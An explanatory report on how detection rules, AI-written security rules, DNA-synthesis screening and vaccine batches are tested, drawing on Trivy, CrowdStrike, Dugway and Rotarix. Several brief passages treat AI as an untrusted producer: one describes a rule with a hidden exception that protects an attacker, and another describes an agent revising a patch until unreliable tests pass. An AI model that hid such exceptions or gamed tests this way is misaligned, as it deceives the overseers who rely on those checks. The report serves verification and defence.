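In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source scanner from the company Aqua Security, and used it to attack its users. Trivy looks for known vulnerabilities in software, and many projects run it automatically as part of each build. Aqua Security (2026) says the attackers first stole credentials and then, because the company did not fully contain the breach at first, used their access again to distribute malicious files.

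The token that gave the attackers access had leaked in late February, according to a timeline on Stéphane Robert's blog. Aqua disclosed the first incident on 1 March and replaced credentials. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious release, version 0.69.4, and redirected version labels for the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. Aqua removed these files about three hours later, but two more malicious versions appeared on Docker Hub, a site for sharing containers, on 22 March.

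Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that the affected copies might have stolen passwords and keys from anyone who downloaded them between 19 March and the early hours of 23 March. One of the affected labels was "latest", so people who always asked for the newest version were exposed. The security company Field Effect reported that the scans appeared to finish normally while the program sent the secrets to the attackers, so users had little reason to suspect anything. Aqua says that its commercial products were not affected.

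Rebuilding Trivy would have exposed the malicious release only if the harmful code was missing from the source used for the rebuild, because otherwise the hashes would have matched. Adding a second scanner might not have been safe either. According to Robert's timeline, attackers also compromised the GitHub component for KICS, another security scanner, on 24 March.

A project can reduce the damage from a compromised scanner by specifying the hash of a version it has checked, instead of a version label that somebody can redirect. It can also run the scanner separately from the rest of the build, because a scanner has to read the code it checks but rarely needs the keys for publishing that code.

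## Validating detection rules and screening tools

A scanner such as Trivy can miss problems even if nobody has tampered with it, because it finds only what matches its detection rules. For example, one rule from the email security company Sublime Security looks for an email with another email attached, where the attached email carries an image file containing program code. Ordinary images rarely need code, so the combination is suspicious.

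A detection rule can miss attacks or flag harmless files. It can also damage the computer that loads it by triggering a fault in the program that reads the rules.

### Sensitivity, specificity and rare attacks

A rule's sensitivity is the share of attacks it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless events it leaves alone. If a rule flags 90 of 100 attacks and 20 of 1,000 harmless events, its sensitivity is 90/100, or 90%, and its specificity is 980/1,000, or 98%.

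Neither number tells the person who receives an alarm how likely it is to be real. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common attacks are among everything the rule examines. Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, and ten of them are attacks. A rule that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events would give these results on an average day:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
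|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each one, the day's alarms take 84 hours, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people. A smaller team would have to skim, and might dismiss some real attacks.

Better sensitivity would hardly help, because a rule that caught every attack would find one more attack every ten days and raise just as many false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would leave about ten false alarms a day, so half of all alarms would be real. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when attacks are this rare, because a rule that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.999% of events.

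The company could instead run a second check on whatever the rule flags. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the rule's, it would let through about one of the 1,000 false alarms and miss one more real attack every ten days. About nine in ten of the remaining alarms would then be real. But if the same odd-looking harmless files set off both the rule and the second check, most of the false alarms would remain.

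Specificity is fairly easy to measure. By the 3/*n* rule for random tests, 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm are good evidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001%. Most large organisations have logged far more events than that. The events should come from the network where the detection rule will run, since software that is normal in one company may look strange in another.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) says that security teams rarely count missed attacks for this reason. A tester can measure how many known attacks a rule catches, but the result applies only to attacks like those, and attackers change their methods to avoid rules.

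### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a new set of detection rules from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The Hacker News (2024) put the number in the millions, and the news round-up *CrowdStrike and Microsoft* put it at 8.5 million. The crash was an accident, and CrowdStrike's own detection engineers, not an AI, wrote the rules.

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor on each computer. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where a memory error can crash the whole computer, not just one program. To keep up with new attacks without replacing the sensor, the company sends it small files of matching criteria, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes as configuration data, not code.

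In February 2024, the company introduced a new type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for five months, partly because the test rules and the first rules sent to customers all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

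On 19 July, the company sent out two more rules of this type, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed the computer.

Before the release, a program called the Content Validator had checked both rules against the written definition, which specified 21 values, and they passed. This was a common-cause failure, because the rule writers and the validator relied on the same wrong definition. Rules written by an AI from that definition would have passed too.

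CrowdStrike had several other checks, but none tested a rule that used the 21st and last field. Its automatic tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in that field, and a stress test used a rule designed to match any value. Several earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines, but this was almost no evidence that a rule using the last field would work.

Even a tester who didn't suspect the number of fields could have found the fault by loading the new file on a computer with the customers' version of the sensor and triggering the activity that the rule was meant to examine. CrowdStrike had tested the rule type this way but not each new rule, and it has since changed its procedures to test every one. It also made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it, and used fuzzing to look for similar faults.

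The company did not release the rules in stages, although doing so would have limited the damage even if every test had missed the fault. If the first stage had covered 1% of the 8.5 million computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. A short wait after the first stage would have been enough to expose the fault, because computers crashed as soon as the sensor used the rule. Other harms take longer to appear. For example, a rule that blocks a program companies run only at the end of the month could pass through every stage unnoticed.

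Rollback, or returning to the previous version, protects computers that have not yet loaded the bad file. It helps less once a computer has crashed, because CrowdStrike's sensor loads early in Windows startup and the computer may crash again before it can download a replacement. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure. A safer design would keep the last working file on each computer and return to it automatically after a crash.

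Releasing a rule in stages also delays protection for those who receive it last, which matters if the rule is meant to stop an attack already under way. CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where they receive these updates. A hospital might reasonably wait a few hours for most rules and accept urgent ones immediately.

Third-party reviewers agreed that attackers could not have exploited the bug, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Security reviewers who looked only for ways to break in might therefore have rated the bug as minor.

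### Rules written by AI

Bertiger and colleagues at Sublime Security tested the company's own AI system, ADÉ. They removed a human-written rule from the system's reference material, gave the AI one malicious email that the rule would have caught, and asked it to write a rule of its own. The AI could check that its rule was valid, try it on the original email, search past emails with it, and revise it.

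The researchers ran both versions on about 45,000 emails that people had submitted to the company for analysis over 14 days, with labels from human experts. They published results for 11 pairs of rules. Adding up those results gives:

| | Rules by people | Rules by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught | 3,345 | 740 |
| False alarms | 66 | 16 |
| Share of alarms that were real | 98.1% | 97.9% |

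An alarm from an AI-written rule was about as likely to be real as one from a human-written rule, but the AI-written rules caught less than a quarter as many malicious emails. An email that set off two rules is counted twice.

Two rules account for most of the gap. For emails whose reply address did not match the sender, the human rule caught 1,557 and the AI rule caught 35. For PDF files designed to get the reader to phone a fraudster, the human rule caught 756 and the AI rule caught 31. On the other nine, the AI rules caught about 65% as many as the human rules. The AI did better on only one rule, for emails impersonating the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, where it caught 116 and the human rule caught 33. The AI's Coinbase rule also produced all 16 of the AI's false alarms.

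Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the AI, which worked from a single email while the people had seen many attacks. But a defender who gives an AI one sample and asks for a rule should expect a similarly narrow one.

The researchers' summary score hides this weakness. It averages the share of a rule's alarms that were real and the share that were both real and raised by no other rule, so missed attacks do not lower it. For fake voicemail notifications, the AI rule caught 6 malicious emails and the human rule caught 304, yet the AI rule scored 0.917 and the human rule 0.826. Across the 11 pairs, the AI rule scored higher in five, lower in five and the same in one. A company that looked only at this score might conclude that the AI and human rules were equally good.

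The share of alarms that are real would probably be lower in ordinary use, because at least 5% of the test emails were malicious, a far higher base rate than in the network example. Together, the AI rules wrongly flagged roughly 0.04% of the harmless emails. On a million harmless emails a day, that would be nearly 400 false alarms. The actual number may be lower, because the harmless emails in the test had been submitted by someone and so probably looked more suspicious than most. Sublime's rules usually trigger a further check by a model or a person, so Sublime can tolerate more false alarms than a company that blocks emails automatically.

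Bertiger and colleagues call their method a holdout test, but they held out the human-written rule, not the attacks. The AI could search past emails while writing its rule, and they do not say whether those emails were separate from the 45,000 test emails. Their results therefore don't show how well the rules would catch attacks the AI had never seen.

The researchers also scored the text of each rule to estimate how easily an attacker could avoid it. Rules lost points for relying on exact addresses or file hashes, which attackers can change quickly, and gained points for relying on behaviour. The AI and human rules had similar scores. The researchers did not run the rules on altered versions of the attacks, which they leave to future work.

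Two more recent evaluations concern Sigma, a widely used format for rules that search logs. *Sigma-Hunter* (October 2026) presents a model trained to write such rules and tests it with rules kept out of its training. The paper measures whether a new rule is valid Sigma, whether the fields it uses suit the type of log, and how another AI model rates it against a human-written reference rule. Sigma-Hunter scored highest on valid syntax, detection logic and overall quality, while gpt-oss:20b, an open model from OpenAI, did slightly better on the choice of fields.

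*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (August 2026) evaluates detection rules that an AI writes from published reports about attacks. It measures how many rules are valid, how closely they match the report, and how many have the same logic or cover the same attack technique as an existing rule. It counts rules with no existing equivalent as newly discovered. Some of these may fill a real gap and others may be useless, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

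Neither set of measures involves running a rule on attack data. *Sigma-Hunter* itself warns that valid syntax does not show that a rule is strong. Similarity to a good rule is somewhat better evidence, but a single wrong field name can stop a rule from ever raising an alarm, and an AI judge may overlook the error. Of the three evaluations, only Sublime's tested rules on real attacks, and none showed that the rules catch attacks new to their author.

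A defender can test whether an AI-written detection rule catches new attacks by splitting the data by date. For example, the AI writes the rule from attacks recorded up to the end of March, and nobody changes it after that. The defender then runs the rule on attacks that first appeared in April and on a large sample of harmless events from the same month. This takes longer than testing on old data, but it is close to how the defender will use the rule.

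Neither test would reveal a hidden exception that protects a particular attacker. Rules often contain exceptions to reduce false alarms, and most are legitimate. Since rules are short, a reviewer can remove each exception in turn and see which false alarms come back. If none do, the exception has no obvious purpose and the author should explain it. Sublime's AI wrote many more comments than most human authors, but the reviewer shouldn't rely on those comments to judge whether an exception is legitimate.

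### How laboratories test biological detectors

People who design tests for biological threats face the same problem of rare targets and harmless lookalikes. AOAC International, which sets standards for laboratory methods, has a Stakeholder Panel on Agent Detection Assays (SPADA) for such tests. (An assay is a test for a particular substance or organism.) *Overview of Performance Standards for Biological Threat Agent Assays* (Beck, Coates and colleagues, 2018) describes the standards the panel had completed for ten threats by October 2017.

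Each standard lists strains of the target that the test must detect, chosen to cover the target's genetic diversity, and near relatives that the test must ignore. For anthrax there are 14 of each. Results on the two lists correspond roughly to a detection rule's sensitivity and specificity, but the lists concentrate on hard cases. A test that can tell anthrax from its closest relatives is unlikely to confuse it with something unrelated.

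The laboratory first tests each target strain once. If the test misses a strain, the laboratory repeats it on that strain 96 times, and it must detect the strain every time. The laboratory tests near relatives of the target at ten times the concentration, which makes a false alarm more likely. If a false alarm occurs, the laboratory repeats that test 96 times and allows no further false alarms.

The number 96 comes from the requirement to show, with 95% confidence, that a test detects its target at least 95% of the time. A laboratory can meet this with at most one miss in 96 trials. A test with a true detection rate of only 95% would do that well about 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the true rate is higher. The single trial for each strain is much weaker evidence, because a test that missed a strain a fifth of the time would still have an 80% chance of passing on it.

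Tests used in the field also have to work in the presence of dirt, insecticides and the DNA of many harmless organisms. For military use, the panel added jet fuel, exhaust and smoke from burning vegetation to the list. Laboratories also try the test on used air filters from real sites, in case they contain an interfering substance that nobody thought to list. A cybersecurity team can do the same by running a new rule on a month of its own logs.

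SPADA's members include government agencies, health institutions and companies. A working group of 10 to 20 experts drafts each standard, and more than two thirds of the voting members must approve it. Before these projects, AOAC's experts judged a method after seeing its results, using general criteria such as whether it was at least as good as the existing method. Now the panel sets the minimum requirements in advance, so a test's maker can't choose the standard that suits its results.

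Outside laboratories can then run the test. In a project that began in 2003, five manufacturers submitted handheld anthrax tests to AOAC, and third-party laboratories evaluated them against agreed criteria. A second round, planned from 2006, was never finished because the US Department of Homeland Security, which was funding it, reorganised.

*Development and Inter-Laboratory Validation of Diagnostics Panel for Detection of Biothreat Bacteria* describes a similar check outside SPADA. Four laboratories ran the same test and agreed on every final result, though one missed a diluted sample in a single repeat. This is good evidence that other people can use the test reliably, but weaker evidence about how it performs on strains that none of the laboratories tried.

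SPADA's lists are fairly short because many of the strains are dangerous and only certified laboratories may handle them. Its standards for the main bacterial threats use about 100 strains in total, according to the panel's guidance, *Recommendations for Developing Molecular Assays for Microbial Pathogen Detection*. Researchers can now use published genomes to check a test against many more strains by computer. The guidance checked a set of older tests this way and found misses, false alarms or both in every one.

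The base rate is even lower for smallpox than in cybersecurity, because smallpox no longer exists in nature. Almost any positive result from a smallpox detector would therefore be false, and it could cause widespread alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest looking for several parts of the virus's genome, since a harmless sample is less likely to match all of them. The National Academies discuss adding a second test to confirm the first in BioWatch, a US programme that monitors the air in cities. The second test needs high specificity, so a laboratory could check it against a longer list of strains and lookalikes.

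An AI company could adopt most of this for detection rules. Somebody other than the rule's author would choose the attacks it must catch and the harmless lookalikes it must ignore, and would set the pass mark beforehand. SPADA publishes its lists, but someone testing an untrusted producer's rules should keep some cases private, as with patches.

### The update to DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. The software compares each order with known sequences of concern, mostly from regulated organisms and toxins, and a match leads to further checks on the order and the customer. An order that passes is not necessarily safe, because a clear result rules out only known threats and close variants, as *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) points out.

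Wittmann and colleagues found that some screening tools did not reliably detect versions of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Several of the tools' makers then updated their software, and the researchers tested it again. They published this work in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the update, the tools detected an average of 97% of the redesigned versions that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives an average of 72%, apparently across all the redesigned versions, including those unlikely to work.

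Which figure matters more depends on whether the predictions are right. If they are, most of the undetected versions are harmless, and flagging them would mainly create work. If they are often wrong, the 28% may include some dangerous versions, and the 97% would be too reassuring.

*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the predictions in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. A redesigned protein could have nearly the same predicted structure as the original without doing the same job. The researchers concluded that current AI tools could not reliably redesign a protein to escape screening and still work. This suggests that the original gap was less dangerous than the software tests alone implied, but the result dates from June 2025, and design tools have had well over a year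 to improve.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, July 2026) reports a harder test of four updated tools, in which the redesigned sequences were split into short pieces. Two tools detected the pieces reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after another upgrade. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other approaches to screening.

The people who tested the update were not independent of the people who made it. The contributors listed in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* include staff of the screening-tool makers Aclid, Battelle and RTX BBN, and of two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Involving the makers made sense because they had to learn of the gap and repair it before it became public, but they also had an interest in showing that their repairs worked.

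Microsoft and its partners sorted the data and code into tiers by how much harm they could do, as Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains. To check the data, outside researchers must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, and state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Publishing everything would have been reckless, and controlled access still allows some outside scrutiny, though it is slower than it was for 1Password's published patches.

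The US standards agency NIST has run a more independent test of ordinary screening. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency prepared 999 sequences, about half of them of concern, and removed the labels. Four developers ran their tools on the sequences, and NIST ran two more tools itself. Every tool had at least 95% sensitivity and at least 97% accuracy. A majority vote of the six classified every sequence correctly, so the tools rarely made the same mistake.

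Some developers co-authored this study, but they did not choose the sequences or see the answers beforehand. Many of the disagreements came from different ideas of what counts as a sequence of concern, which better software alone can't settle. The test did not include AI-redesigned sequences, so it does not show whether the update worked.

Half of the test sequences were of concern, but very few real orders are likely to be. On average, the tools wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless sequences. At that rate, a supplier would have to investigate about 100 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless orders, possibly without finding a dangerous order. Laird and colleagues warn that such work tires reviewers and could lead them to miss a real threat. An update that detects more redesigned proteins therefore also needs a test on harmless orders, to check that it does not simply flag far more of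 everything.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that the United States require screening and base the rules on NIST's benchmarks. This would give toolmakers less control over how others judge their products. The benchmarks would also need regular additions, including AI-redesigned sequences that the toolmakers have not seen, because a fixed set would gradually come to measure how well each tool handles old threats.

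## Independent testing of vaccines and other biological countermeasures

A company can run its DNA-screening software on the same test orders as often as it likes, but testing a vaccine dose uses it up. A laboratory therefore has to judge thousands of doses from a small sample. If only a few doses contain something harmful, the sample may well include none of them.

### The Cutter incident

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus that the manufacturer had inactivated, or treated so that it could not infect anyone but would still train the immune system. In April 1955, the US government licensed the vaccine in less than a day and relied on the manufacturers' own quality checks, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Some of the batches released by Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, contained live virus even though they had passed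 the company's tests for it.

The official findings came out that August. TIME's *Cutter Verdict* reported that an estimated 401,000 children had received Cutter's vaccine in the two weeks before its recall. Of these, 79 developed polio, as did 90 of their contacts. Six of the 17 batches had caused an abnormally high number of cases. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs* gives a later estimate of 220,000 infections, 164 people paralysed and 10 deaths. The number of infections is much higher because most people who catch polio never become seriously ill.

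About one vaccinated child in 5,000 developed polio. A doctor who had vaccinated a few hundred children would probably have seen no cases, and even a trial of 5,000 children would have had a 37% chance of producing none.

The US Public Health Service blamed both the vaccine and its own safety tests. Manufacturers had expected the live virus to disappear after a predictable length of treatment, but the service found that it "not infrequently" remained after that point, according to *Salk Vaccine*, a June 1955 newspaper report. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's 2006 review of Paul Offit's book of the same name, also lists the manufacturers' incomplete understanding of the process among the causes.

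Offit's history also describes two missed warnings. Cutter had found live virus in other batches and thrown them away, but the rules did not require it to tell the government. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, reported that monkeys became paralysed after she injected them with Cutter's vaccine. Her independent test had found the problem, but nobody with the power to act used the result, and the vaccine was still licensed.

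The government suspended the vaccination programme and introduced stricter tests. The Press' *Vaccine Passes New Tests* (1955) reported that on 6 June the government cleared about a million doses made by another company, Eli Lilly, under these tests. The government also replaced the small laboratory that had overseen vaccines with a larger division, whose work later passed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

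### What a sample can miss

Suppose a batch of vaccine contains an average of one live virus particle per litre, evenly mixed, and a laboratory tests 60 millilitres. The sample contains 0.06 particles on average. To find how often it contains none, imagine dividing it into *n* drops, each too small to hold more than one particle. Each drop is clean with probability 1 − 0.06/*n*, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − 0.06/*n*)^*n*. As the drops get smaller, this approaches e^−0.06, or about 0.94, so the laboratory would pass the batch about 94% of the time.

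In general, if a batch has *c* live particles per litre, a sample of *V* litres contains none of them with probability e^(−*cV*). For one particle per litre:

| Sample | Average number of live particles in the sample | Chance that it contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 60 millilitres | 0.06 | 94% |
| 500 millilitres | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 litre | 1 | 37% |
| 3 litres | 3 | 5% |
| 10 litres | 10 | 0.005% (one in 22,000) |

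The three-litre row applies the same 3/*n* rule used for software tests. Finding no live particles in three litres is good evidence that the batch has less than one live particle per litre.

At one live particle per litre, a batch of 100 litres would contain about 100 live particles. If each dose is one millilitre, about 100 of the 100,000 doses would contain a live particle. How many of the people who received those doses fell ill would depend on the virus.

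The table's figures hold only if the test detects every live particle in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the chance that a three-litre sample looks clean rises from 5% to 22%. Uneven mixing also makes contamination easier to miss. If the particles stick together in clumps of ten, there is only one clump for every ten litres, and a three-litre sample misses them all 74% of the time.

Larger samples help, and so does looking at many batches together. Suppose 20 batches all have one live particle per litre and the laboratory tests 60 millilitres of each. Any one batch will probably pass, but the chance that all 20 pass is only 30%. A single failure is therefore a reason to doubt the passing batches made by the same process. Under the 1955 rules, Cutter could discard its failed batches and report only the passes to the government.

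### The Dugway anthrax shipments

The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah supplied dead anthrax bacteria to laboratories developing detectors, treatments and other protection against biological attack. Anthrax bacteria form spores, thick-walled resting cells that are very hard to kill. Dugway treated the spores with radiation, tested part of each batch for survivors, and issued a "death certificate" if it found none.

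On 22 May 2015, a private company that had received one of these samples told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that the sample contained live spores. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had certified 86 batches as dead since 2004 and still had 33 of them. Dugway retested those 33 with a new CDC method and found live spores in 17.

Samples from the 17 batches had reached 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports 575 shipments. The concentrations were low, and the Army concluded that the public had not been at risk. GAO knew of no infections from this or any similar incident it studied.

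The Defense Department's own review, published in July 2015, said the key issue was the failure to detect spores that had survived the radiation treatment, rather than the failure of the treatment itself, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. Dugway tested only 5% of each batch, the smallest share among the department's four anthrax laboratories, although it produced the largest amounts.

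If a laboratory tests 5% of a batch, each live spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part. A batch with one live spore would pass 95% of the time, and a batch with ten would pass 60% of the time. The chance of missing every live spore would fall below 5% only if the batch had at least 59 of them. But US rules treated a batch with even one live spore as live anthrax. As the Army pointed out, a laboratory could guarantee that a batch met this standard only by testing all of it, which would leave nothing to ship.

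Testing a bigger sample might still not have revealed the live spores. The Defense Department's review noted that Dugway began its tests very soon after irradiating the spores, and that damaged spores may grow too slowly for a test to detect. The Army could not tell whether the CDC's method would have found live spores at the time or whether some spores had recovered in storage. If some had recovered, a certificate could have been accurate when Dugway issued it but wrong years later.

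A senior Dugway official told GAO that when staff found live spores in a batch, they gave it more radiation and retested it until it passed. This practice weakened any test Dugway used. If a test misses the live spores in a contaminated batch half the time and the extra radiation does nothing, the batch has a 75% chance of passing by the second attempt and an 88% chance by the third. An AI agent that revises a patch until it passes unreliable tests also gets repeated chances to pass with a faulty patch. Dugway's repeated failures should have prompted a review of both the treatment and the test, but GAO found that they never did.

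The Army's investigators could not trace the failure to a single cause. They found that managers had tolerated complacency since at least 2008, and that some staff had carelessly produced or manipulated the documents behind the death certificates. Outside inspectors missed these problems because they checked written procedures and cleanliness but not how Dugway made the material. They came every two or three years, usually by appointment.

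### What changed after Dugway

Nobody knew how common such failures were. The federal programme that regulates dangerous pathogens reported to GAO that 10 had occurred between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found another 11. In six of the 21, the laboratory's written method was at fault, in some cases because staff had borrowed it from another laboratory without checking that it worked in their own.

At one university, a heating device had not reached the right temperature, and researchers moved live bacteria out of the secure laboratory without testing them. Officials said the university had done the procedure "thousands of times" and the samples had always been dead. That record was good evidence that the method normally worked, but it couldn't show that the heater was working that day.

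New federal rules followed in 2017. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a laboratory that inactivates a dangerous organism for later use must now test the method on its own premises to confirm that it works, even if the method is already published. It must repeat the tests if it starts treating more concentrated material, and review the method every year and after any failure. The scientist in charge must sign a certificate for each sample, never in advance, and a copy must accompany every shipment to another institution. Anthrax has additional rules. Laboratories must also now report inactivation failures as such, which GAO had recommended so that regulators could count the failures and study their causes.

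These rules would have made it harder for Dugway to ignore its failures. They still allow the same laboratory to carry out the treatment, run the test and issue the certificate, and the scientist who signs doesn't have to have been present. The programme lets each laboratory make most decisions about how often to test later samples. The most independent check in the Dugway case was a customer's test of the material it received.

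### A pig virus in a rotavirus vaccine

The tests used at Cutter and Dugway were designed to detect the hazard that was present, but they missed it. In 2010, a vaccine turned out to contain a virus that the required tests could not have detected.

GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine Rotarix protects infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Victoria and colleagues, a team outside the company, tested new virus-detection methods on eight live vaccines, expecting to find only the viruses that were supposed to be there. Delwart, a member of the team, said in analytica-world's *New detection technique used in analysis of vaccines* that seven of the eight were clean. The eighth, Rotarix, contained DNA from porcine circovirus 1, which commonly infects pigs.

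The required tests put vaccine material into cell cultures and live animals and look for signs of infection, such as damaged cells or sick mice. They miss any virus that grows without causing these signs. Victoria and colleagues used sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample so that a computer can compare it with known viruses. Sequencing can detect a virus that causes no signs of infection, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which virus to look for.

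The FDA and GlaxoSmithKline confirmed the result. On 22 March 2010, the FDA recommended that American doctors temporarily stop using Rotarix. It announced in *Components of Extraneous Virus Detected in Rotarix Vaccine; No Known Safety Risk* (2010) that the viral material had been present since the early stages of development, including during the clinical trials. According to *Porcine circovirus type 1 was undetected in vaccine but could be cultured*, the most likely source was a pig-derived ingredient that the manufacturer used to grow the cells in which it made the vaccine. The same paper reports that Rotarix contained infectious pig virus as well as loose fragments of DNA.

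Merck's competing vaccine, RotaTeq, at first seemed to be free of pig virus, but six weeks later Merck's studies found DNA fragments from two pig viruses in it. American doctors who had switched to RotaTeq to avoid the contamination had been giving children a vaccine that contained some of the same material.

The FDA consulted its expert committee on 7 May and lifted the suspension about a week later. The Delaware Division of Public Health's *Update on Recommendations for the Use of Rotavirus Vaccines* (2010) relays the FDA's reasons: neither pig virus was known to make people ill, the risk was theoretical, the benefits were known, and the vaccines had strong safety records in trials with tens of thousands of participants and in the millions of people vaccinated since.

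The trials are stronger evidence here than they would be for most contaminants, because the participants received the contaminated vaccine. People also seem to swallow the virus fairly often. *A Multi-Center, Qualitative Assessment of Pediatrician and Maternal Perspectives on Rotavirus Vaccines* cites its detection in 5% of stool samples from American adults, probably because they had eaten pork. But even a large trial can miss a harm that is very rare or takes decades to appear.

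The European Union kept Rotarix available during the US pause, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended continued use where rotavirus was common. The FDA estimated at the time that rotavirus killed more than 500,000 infants a year, mostly in poorer countries. The United States had another vaccine and few rotavirus deaths, so a two-month pause was a reasonable precaution there. In a country with many rotavirus deaths and no other vaccine, the same pause could have led to far more child deaths than the pig virus was likely to cause.

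### How much sequencing adds

The discovery led regulators to take sequencing seriously, according to *Report of the fourth conference on next-generation sequencing (NGS)* (Khan, Mallet and colleagues, 2025). An international guideline adopted in November 2023 allows sequencing to replace the animal tests and to supplement or replace the cell cultures.

*Evaluation of high-throughput sequencing for replacing the conventional adventitious virus detection assays* (Chin, Tsou and colleagues, 2025) compared the three kinds of test directly. Researchers from the FDA and several companies added known amounts of two viruses to material from a drug-manufacturing process, then sent samples to three laboratories without revealing what each contained. All three laboratories used sequencing, two used cell cultures and one used animals. The table shows the smallest amount each method detected, in copies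 of the virus's genome per millilitre. A range means the laboratories differed.

| Method | Respiratory syncytial virus | Reovirus |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing, looking for the known virus | 1,000 to 100,000 | 14,000 to 1.4 million |
| Cell cultures | 100 to 100,000 | 14 (the least anyone tested) |
| Animals | Missed at 10 million | 14,000 |

The animal tests missed the first virus completely, which supports replacing them. The case for replacing cell cultures is weaker, because they detected reovirus at a thousandth of the amount that the best sequencing laboratory needed. The comparison somewhat favours the older tests, since Chin and colleagues chose viruses that at least one of those tests could detect. They left out the pig virus found in Rotarix because the older tests would have missed it.

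Sequencing also did worse when the laboratories searched for any virus at all, which is the job regulators most want it for. Two of the three laboratories became about ten times less sensitive, and one of those missed the reovirus at every level it tested. The third instead found small amounts of respiratory syncytial virus in a sample to which nobody had added any, and traced them to another strain that its sequencing facility had handled earlier.

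Since sequencing and cell cultures miss different things, using both seems safer than choosing between them.

### Independent batch release

In many countries, a manufacturer can't sell a batch of vaccine on the strength of its own tests. A government laboratory has to approve the batch first, which regulators call independent batch release or lot release. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer makes and tests the batch, then summarises how it did so and what the tests found.
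2. It sends the summary to the government laboratory, usually with samples.
3. The laboratory checks the results against the limits in the product's licence and compares them with earlier batches.
4. It may repeat some of the tests, such as the one for potency, which measures how strong the vaccine is.
5. It issues a certificate or refuses to release the batch.

WHO's guidelines on lot release set review of the summary as the minimum check for every batch of vaccine. Each country decides which tests to repeat and how often, based on the product's risks and the manufacturer's record. A country without a suitable laboratory can rely on another country's certificate.

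European countries share the work through a network of government laboratories coordinated by the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines and HealthCare. One laboratory tests a batch, normally within 60 days, and the other participating countries accept its certificate instead of retesting it.

Independent testing costs money, uses up doses and sometimes laboratory animals, and can delay a vaccine by weeks. The government laboratory often tests at the same time as the manufacturer to reduce the delay, which matters most during an outbreak.

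Manufacturers object that the government is paying to repeat work they have already done. They have a point when contamination is rare, because a second test would probably miss it too. If a batch contains one live particle per litre and the manufacturer and the government each test 60 millilitres, the chance that both samples are clean is 89%, compared with 94% for one sample. Repeating a test also adds nothing if the method can't detect the problem. A government laboratory could have repeated the required tests on every batch of Rotarix without finding the pig virus.

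A second laboratory is more useful for catching problems at the first, such as a faulty instrument or a false record. It can also compare batches from different manufacturers and notice when a product is slowly getting weaker. These advantages seem large enough to justify reviewing every batch's records. The case for repeating every test on every batch is weaker, particularly when a manufacturer has produced consistent results for years. Laboratories might do more good by spending some of the money for repeat tests on occasional tests with a different method.

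### Medicines designed by AI

An AI can now propose an antibody, a vaccine component or a drug molecule within hours. Regulators ask for much the same evidence as they would for one proposed by a chemist. The developer has to show what the product contains, show that it can make the product consistently, test for toxic effects, and run trials in people. This is the right approach to an untrusted producer because none of the evidence depends on how the product was designed.

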